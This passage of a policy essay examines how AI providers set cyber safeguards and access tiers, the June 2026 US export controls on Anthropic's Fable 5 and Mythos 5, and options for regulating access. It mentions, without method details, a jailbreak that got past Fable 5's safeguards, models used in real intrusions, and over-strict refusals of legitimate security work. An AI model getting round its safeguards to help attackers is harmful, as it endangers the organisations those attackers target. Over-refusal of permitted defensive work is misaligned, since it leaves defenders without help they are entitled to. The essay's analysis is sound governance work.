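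Anthropic's approval rule is stronger because the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company. But the policy barely governs the cyber safeguards that customers complain about most. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but none of the policy's four capability thresholds concerns cyberattacks, so Anthropic could loosen its cyber classifiers to attract customers without breaking any of these commitments.

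### Pressures towards stricter safeguards

Weak safeguards can also cost a provider money. The US government imposed its June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at least partly because of a report that users could get around the models' protections. Begeek notes that Fable 5 returned to general access on 1 July, while Mythos 5 reopened only to approved American organisations.

Suppose, hypothetically, that security customers provide 3% of a provider's annual revenue and strict safeguards drive away a fifth of that business. The provider loses 0.6% of its revenue. If a government instead stops all sales for two weeks, the provider loses almost 4%. A real shutdown might cost less, because some customers would switch to the provider's older models. But even a provider that cared only about money might choose strict safeguards if it thought a shutdown was likely enough.

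The threat of government action can also make safeguards too strict. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of security leaders warned the intervention could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A provider that fears a shutdown may block legitimate, low-risk work.

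Lawsuits push in the same direction, because someone harmed by a model's answer has a clearer complaint than someone who got a refusal. However, a hacked company would have to trace its loss to a particular provider, which is difficult if the attacker used several models. Providers can also pass on some of the cost. OpenAI, for example, makes its biology customers cover certain third-party claims.

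A provider's reputation matters too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Embarrassment wasn't the only reason, since Constantin reports that OpenAI was also responding to evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

An enterprise buyer may need different safety settings for different uses. A bank doesn't want its customer service assistant to explain how to attack a server, but its security team may need that explanation. A strict default with exceptions for named staff serves the bank best. There is little public evidence that companies choose providers for their strictness. OpenAI evidently thinks control helps sell its partner programme, though, since it advertises monitoring, human review and limits on what each product can do.

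Anthropic provides the best recent evidence that revenue doesn't decide everything. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Every delay gives rivals time to catch up, but Anthropic can still sell its existing models, so the pause may cost it less than it appears to.

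### The charge that restriction creates scarcity

Some critics think restricting access is good for business. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* accuses Anthropic of repeatedly marketing Mythos as a "doomsday cybermachine" that only carefully vetted users can have. A model that few people can get may seem more powerful, and approved vendors can advertise Anthropic's approval. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher, objected in the July interviews to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security.

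Anthropic can reply that it gave up sales by restricting Mythos to give defenders a head start. Both sides could be right, because a restriction can both prevent harm and make a product more desirable.

A provider's response to changing circumstances can help show whether it restricts a model for safety or to create scarcity. If the reason is safety, it should loosen the restriction once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it should give access to qualified defenders who can't pay much. If it wants scarcity, it has a reason to keep the restriction anyway and favour its largest customers.

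Anthropic's record is inconclusive. The company has widened access and supported open-source security work, but individuals still can't apply for help with exploit development. Fasano and colleagues say models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", which is a reason to reconsider who can use abilities at that level, though not necessarily the stronger abilities of its successors.

### Keeping sales out of the decision

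OpenAI tells Daybreak applicants that "A commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access." This rule helps by stopping salespeople from promising access to close a deal. But the word "alone" means a purchase could still count in an applicant's favour. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a large vendor can demonstrate more easily than a small testing firm. A stronger rule would exclude the value of a contract from the decision and withhold that information from reviewers.

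Sales staff could still help customers collect documents, but they shouldn't be able to lobby the reviewers, and the reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on revenue. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether its reviewers are separate from its sales team. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who reviews major contracts for consistency with its safety policy. That check is useful for catastrophic risks, but the policy barely covers ordinary cyber access.

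Separating reviewers from sales also achieves little if an executive can quietly overrule the reviewers. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on its safety group's recommendations, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports together. Chief executives are responsible for revenue as well as safety. Companies should record each time an executive overrules a reviewer, with the reason, and show the records to board members who have no role in sales.

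A provider should publish approvals, rejections and waiting times by tier and customer size to help outsiders detect favouritism. OpenAI's count of organisations approved for Daybreak doesn't show how many applicants it rejected. If a provider approves 90% of large customers and 50% of small ones, the large ones may simply have better evidence, so it should also compare applicants who submitted similar evidence. If a gap remains, differences in evidence don't fully explain it.

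Outside reviewers should examine any major loosening of a default or an access tier. They would need the false positive and false negative rates from before and after the change to tell whether the classifier improved or the provider just loosened the threshold. If the provider only moved the threshold, it should explain why the benefit is worth the extra help to attackers. Providers update classifiers too often for outsiders to approve every change in advance, but reviewers could check a sample of the smaller changes every few months.

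The companies have some suitable rules for choosing such reviewers. Anthropic's policy bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and the Trust must approve each choice. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But Anthropic requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or when the Trust asks for one, so a commercial decision to loosen a cyber classifier wouldn't necessarily lead to a review.

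### Signs that revenue is setting the threshold

Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, so a critic or regulator should ask for the evidence that would settle the question.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider loosens a safeguard soon after a rival's release | The rival's model can already do the same work | Tests of both models on the specific tasks |
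| Large customers get access with weaker evidence | They have safeguards that small firms lack | The reasons for approval, with contract values removed |
| The provider grants exceptions before writing criteria for them | An emergency required a quick decision | A later review, and whether others in the same position got access |
| Refusals fall mainly for profitable uses | Those uses had the most wrongful refusals | Error rates for paying and non-paying users |
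| A restriction continues after good substitutes appear, while the provider sells exemptions | The substitutes are weaker at the tasks that matter | The date and results of the last review |

Another warning sign is a company weakening the team that can object to a release. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. An organisation chart wouldn't show whether the team had lost influence. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing how often, before and after July, its safety reviewers recommended delaying a release or adding safeguards, and how often its leadership followed their advice.

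## Deciding what governments should require

In June 2026 the US government began deciding which customers could use some American models, a choice it had mostly left to the companies. Although Congress had passed no law for this purpose, that month the government called for a voluntary review framework, imposed export controls on two models and informally asked a company to limit the release of a third.

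### The US restrictions of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. According to Gizmodo, an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

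Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released that week. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would essentially halt new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out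 in law. The administration blamed the company. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's handling of the weakness had damaged the government's trust.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Amazon's report demonstrated one exploit, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. Alex Stamos, who reviewed an Amazon analysis of the research, also found no risk that other public models didn't already present. The weakness therefore seems to have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials may have feared that someone would extend the method to more dangerous tasks, but they published neither the order nor their evidence, so outsiders couldn't check.

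On 26 June, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the government lifted all the controls. The government restored the less restricted model first, in effect trusting the vetting of Mythos users more than Fable's classifiers.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day as the partial lifting. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview at the government's request for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI needed permission to include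 these partners or only told officials who they were. Quartz (2026) calls the arrangement a government-curated list that went beyond the voluntary framework.

OpenAI argued that this shouldn't become the normal process, because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release, which has since happened. The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

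### How matters stand now

The administration finished its voluntary framework on 1 August and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), doesn't plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework requires high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who has access to them. It is unclear which partners will get early access, or whether foreign governments can qualify.

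Large companies had more influence over the framework than small ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They reportedly persuaded the White House to let them keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model during development, without government interference. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, and that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

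The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents. The government has a good reason to hide its test questions, since developers could train a model to do badly on them. But that isn't a reason to hide who may apply, how long a decision takes or how to appeal.

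The government also helps decide who gets Specialized Access, Anthropic's least restricted cyber tier. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government", which leaves unclear whether officials can veto an applicant. Their involvement makes more sense here than it did for Sol, because the tier covers attacks on critical infrastructure, and the government may know about threats to that infrastructure that Anthropic doesn't.

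It is unsettled whether the Commerce Department could repeat its June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't one. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant the power the order assumed. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government restored the service when it lifted the controls, but it didn't give up its claim to this power.

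### What European and state laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. It doesn't prescribe identity checks or any other particular safeguard. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

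The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific and lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. This covers lawsuits and account suspensions, the two problems that voluntary safe harbours try to solve. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and the promise doesn't cover researchers it rejects.

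American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they use outside assessors, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires developers to check customers' identities or give independent researchers access.

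California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves a gap for hacking that a person directs. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the hacker who broke into 14 companies directed his models throughout. His attacks would probably fall outside that part of the definition, even if they had done enough damage to count as catastrophic.

None of these laws limits wrongful refusals, so a provider risks a penalty for blocking too little but not for blocking an incident responder's legitimate work. A legislature could partly correct this imbalance, with little added burden, by requiring providers to publish their wrongful-refusal rates alongside their safety reports.

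### Five options for access rules

Governments can combine these options, and each suits a different level of risk.

| Option | Who bears the cost | Likely failure | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave access to providers | Providers, and victims of misuse | Rules vary by company and follow revenue | Exporters classifying their own goods |
| Require minimum identity checks | Providers and their customers | Attackers use stolen identities; honest people lack documents | Customer checks at banks |
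| Create a shared credential | Issuers, providers and applicants | One mistake spreads to every provider | Banks relying on each other's checks |
| Have government approve customers | Taxpayers, and applicants who wait | Slow or political decisions | Registration of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens |
| Require research access or protection | Providers | Narrow access, or attackers posing as researchers | Bank examiners; export exemptions for published research |

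**Letting providers decide who gets access** means they can change their tiers as quickly as their models change, but Toh and Jain note that this approach lacks independent verification. A government could improve on it by borrowing from export control, where exporters usually decide for themselves whether a product needs a licence, but apply a list the government publishes and face penalties for mistakes. The government could publish a list of capabilities that require vetted access, such as building working exploits for unpatched software, and leave providers to run the vetting.

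**Minimum identity checks** would stop providers from attracting customers by skipping verification. American banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and a similar rule could apply to anyone who wants looser cyber or biology safeguards. It shouldn't apply to everyone, because of the expense and the loss of privacy. If a check costs $2, verifying 10,000 security customers costs $20,000, but verifying 100 million ordinary users costs $200 million and links each person's name to everything they ask.

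The rule would also have to cover companies that host open-weight models, or an attacker could rent one without showing identification. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Even a universal check would miss attackers who run a model on their own machines.

A shared credential would let a security researcher prove her identity and qualifications once. An approved issuer, perhaps a national cyber emergency team, would check her evidence and give her a digitally signed certificate. Each provider would verify the signature, confirm that the issuer hadn't revoked the certificate, and decide which tier to offer her. Small testing firms would benefit most, because they could stop repeating the same paperwork for every provider.

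Some invented numbers illustrate the main risk. Suppose five providers each wrongly accept 10% of attackers and wrongly reject 10% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting into at least one. With a shared credential, that chance falls to 10%, but a successful attacker gets into all five. An honest applicant's chance of being rejected by all five rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since the same forged document might fool several providers, so a shared credential would change these chances by less.

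Providers should treat a credential as strong evidence but not approve its holder automatically, and they should still accept direct applications from people without one. Similarly, American banks are allowed but not required to rely on another regulated institution's identity checks if the reliance is reasonable and the other institution certifies its procedures every year.

Privacy is harder to resolve. If the credential gives every provider the same identifier, providers could discover that one person is splitting an attack between two models, as the hacker did, but they could also build a joint record of a researcher's work. The issuer could instead give her a different identifier at each provider and link those identifiers only after an independent reviewer sees evidence of serious misuse.

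**Government approval of customers** gives officials the most control and should apply to the fewest people. In the US programme for dangerous pathogens, regulations list the materials covered, the law bars certain people, such as fugitives, the FBI checks individuals, and applicants can appeal. The June list of customers for Sol resembled this programme only in that officials made the decision. It had no published criteria or appeal process.

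Staffing also limits how widely a government could use this option. Ten reviewers who each decide two applications a week could handle about 1,000 a year, but OpenAI's Daybreak alone had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. According to the Brennan Center, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies setting up the new tests, has lost a third of its staff. Approval might work for requests involving attacks on power grids or research on listed pathogens, but it would be far too slow for malware analysis.

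Officials can also widen access. Trump's order directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government could vouch for small defenders that a provider has little commercial reason to seek out.

**Research access and legal protection** need separate rules. A law could bar providers from suing or suspending researchers who register, avoid harming real users and report what they find. It could separately require providers to let a few evaluators, appointed by a public body or independent panel, access internal models.

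Bank supervision is the closest precedent for internal access, because examiners can demand records that a bank would prefer to keep private. For outside research, US export rules are a useful example because they generally exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a university doesn't need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague. The EU's code could be a first draft for a law, provided the law also protects researchers whom the provider didn't choose.

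If governments set access tiers, someone has to decide which capabilities belong in each tier. Toh and Jain find legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse, and prefer independent bodies that certify tiers against published tests. Under their proposal, an international standards body would publish common criteria, much as engineers maintain shared protocols for the internet. This could spare providers from running incompatible programmes in different countries, but governments would probably keep control of decisions about weapons and critical infrastructure.

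### Foreign researchers and allied countries

Nationality is weak evidence of whether someone will misuse a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 200 is malicious and that foreign users send 60% of the legitimate requests and 80% of the malicious ones. A request from a foreign user would then have about a 1 in 150 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 200 for all requests. A ban on foreign users would block 60% of legitimate requests, and some attackers would get around it by using an American's account.

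A nationality rule also requires a provider to check Americans' citizenship, since the provider can't exempt citizens without identifying them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An employer might respond by barring its foreign engineers from advanced models altogether, even if no rule requires it.

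The June order applied to allies and rivals alike. One of its legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) includes the complaint that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes still let advanced chips go to China. As Anthropic described the order, it even covered British staff at AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

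Foreign customers also have to plan for the next ban. A hospital in Canada or a bank in Germany might keep an open-weight model as a backup, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The US would then lose the business and the ability to monitor misuse through its own providers.

Existing export rules contain a better approach. The Strategic Trade Authorization exception lets American companies send many controlled goods to listed allied countries without a separate licence for each shipment, as long as the recipient accepts certain conditions. For AI, the US could recognise credentials from allied governments and reserve individual review for the riskiest uses. Researchers from countries outside the list should still be able to qualify through an employer or sponsor, since otherwise the rule would exclude them because of their nationality.

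### Limiting political favouritism

In a comment to O'Brien's news agency, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the June decisions as "No law. No process. No oversight." The government's history with Anthropic also gave reason to worry about bias. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic was challenging the government in court when Commerce issued the order.

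OpenAI had to restrict its model, Sol, too, which is some evidence that the administration wasn't simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. But OpenAI could negotiate before the launch, and its chief executive spoke to the commerce secretary two days beforehand, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using. The difference might reflect the report about Fable 5, the timing of the releases or politics. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which, and a company that wants approval has a reason to avoid criticising the administration.

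The government's other interests could make this worse. O'Brien notes that Trump has suggested that the government could own a stake in leading AI companies. Officials could then gain financially by delaying a rival's release. Political appointees can also influence the technical evidence. In June, Gizmodo reported that officials had directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluation reports, although the centre published results on Kimi K3 in July.

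A law can reduce opportunities for favouritism by defining which capabilities justify a restriction and applying the same test to every company. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The weakness Amazon reported would score low on the first criterion. The companies shouldn't write the final version alone, because they would be setting the standard for recalling their own products. But to apply the first criterion, officials would have to run the same requests on rival models before acting against one company.

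Rejected companies and customers also need a way to challenge a decision. The June executive order states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a statute should require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to a court or independent tribunal, which could hear secret evidence in private where necessary. It should also require regular figures on approvals and rejections, broken down by company size and country.

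Officials will sometimes need to act before they can finish a full review. The law could let them suspend a model for up to seven days, and longer only if an independent reviewer found that the model gave attackers significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days without any such finding.
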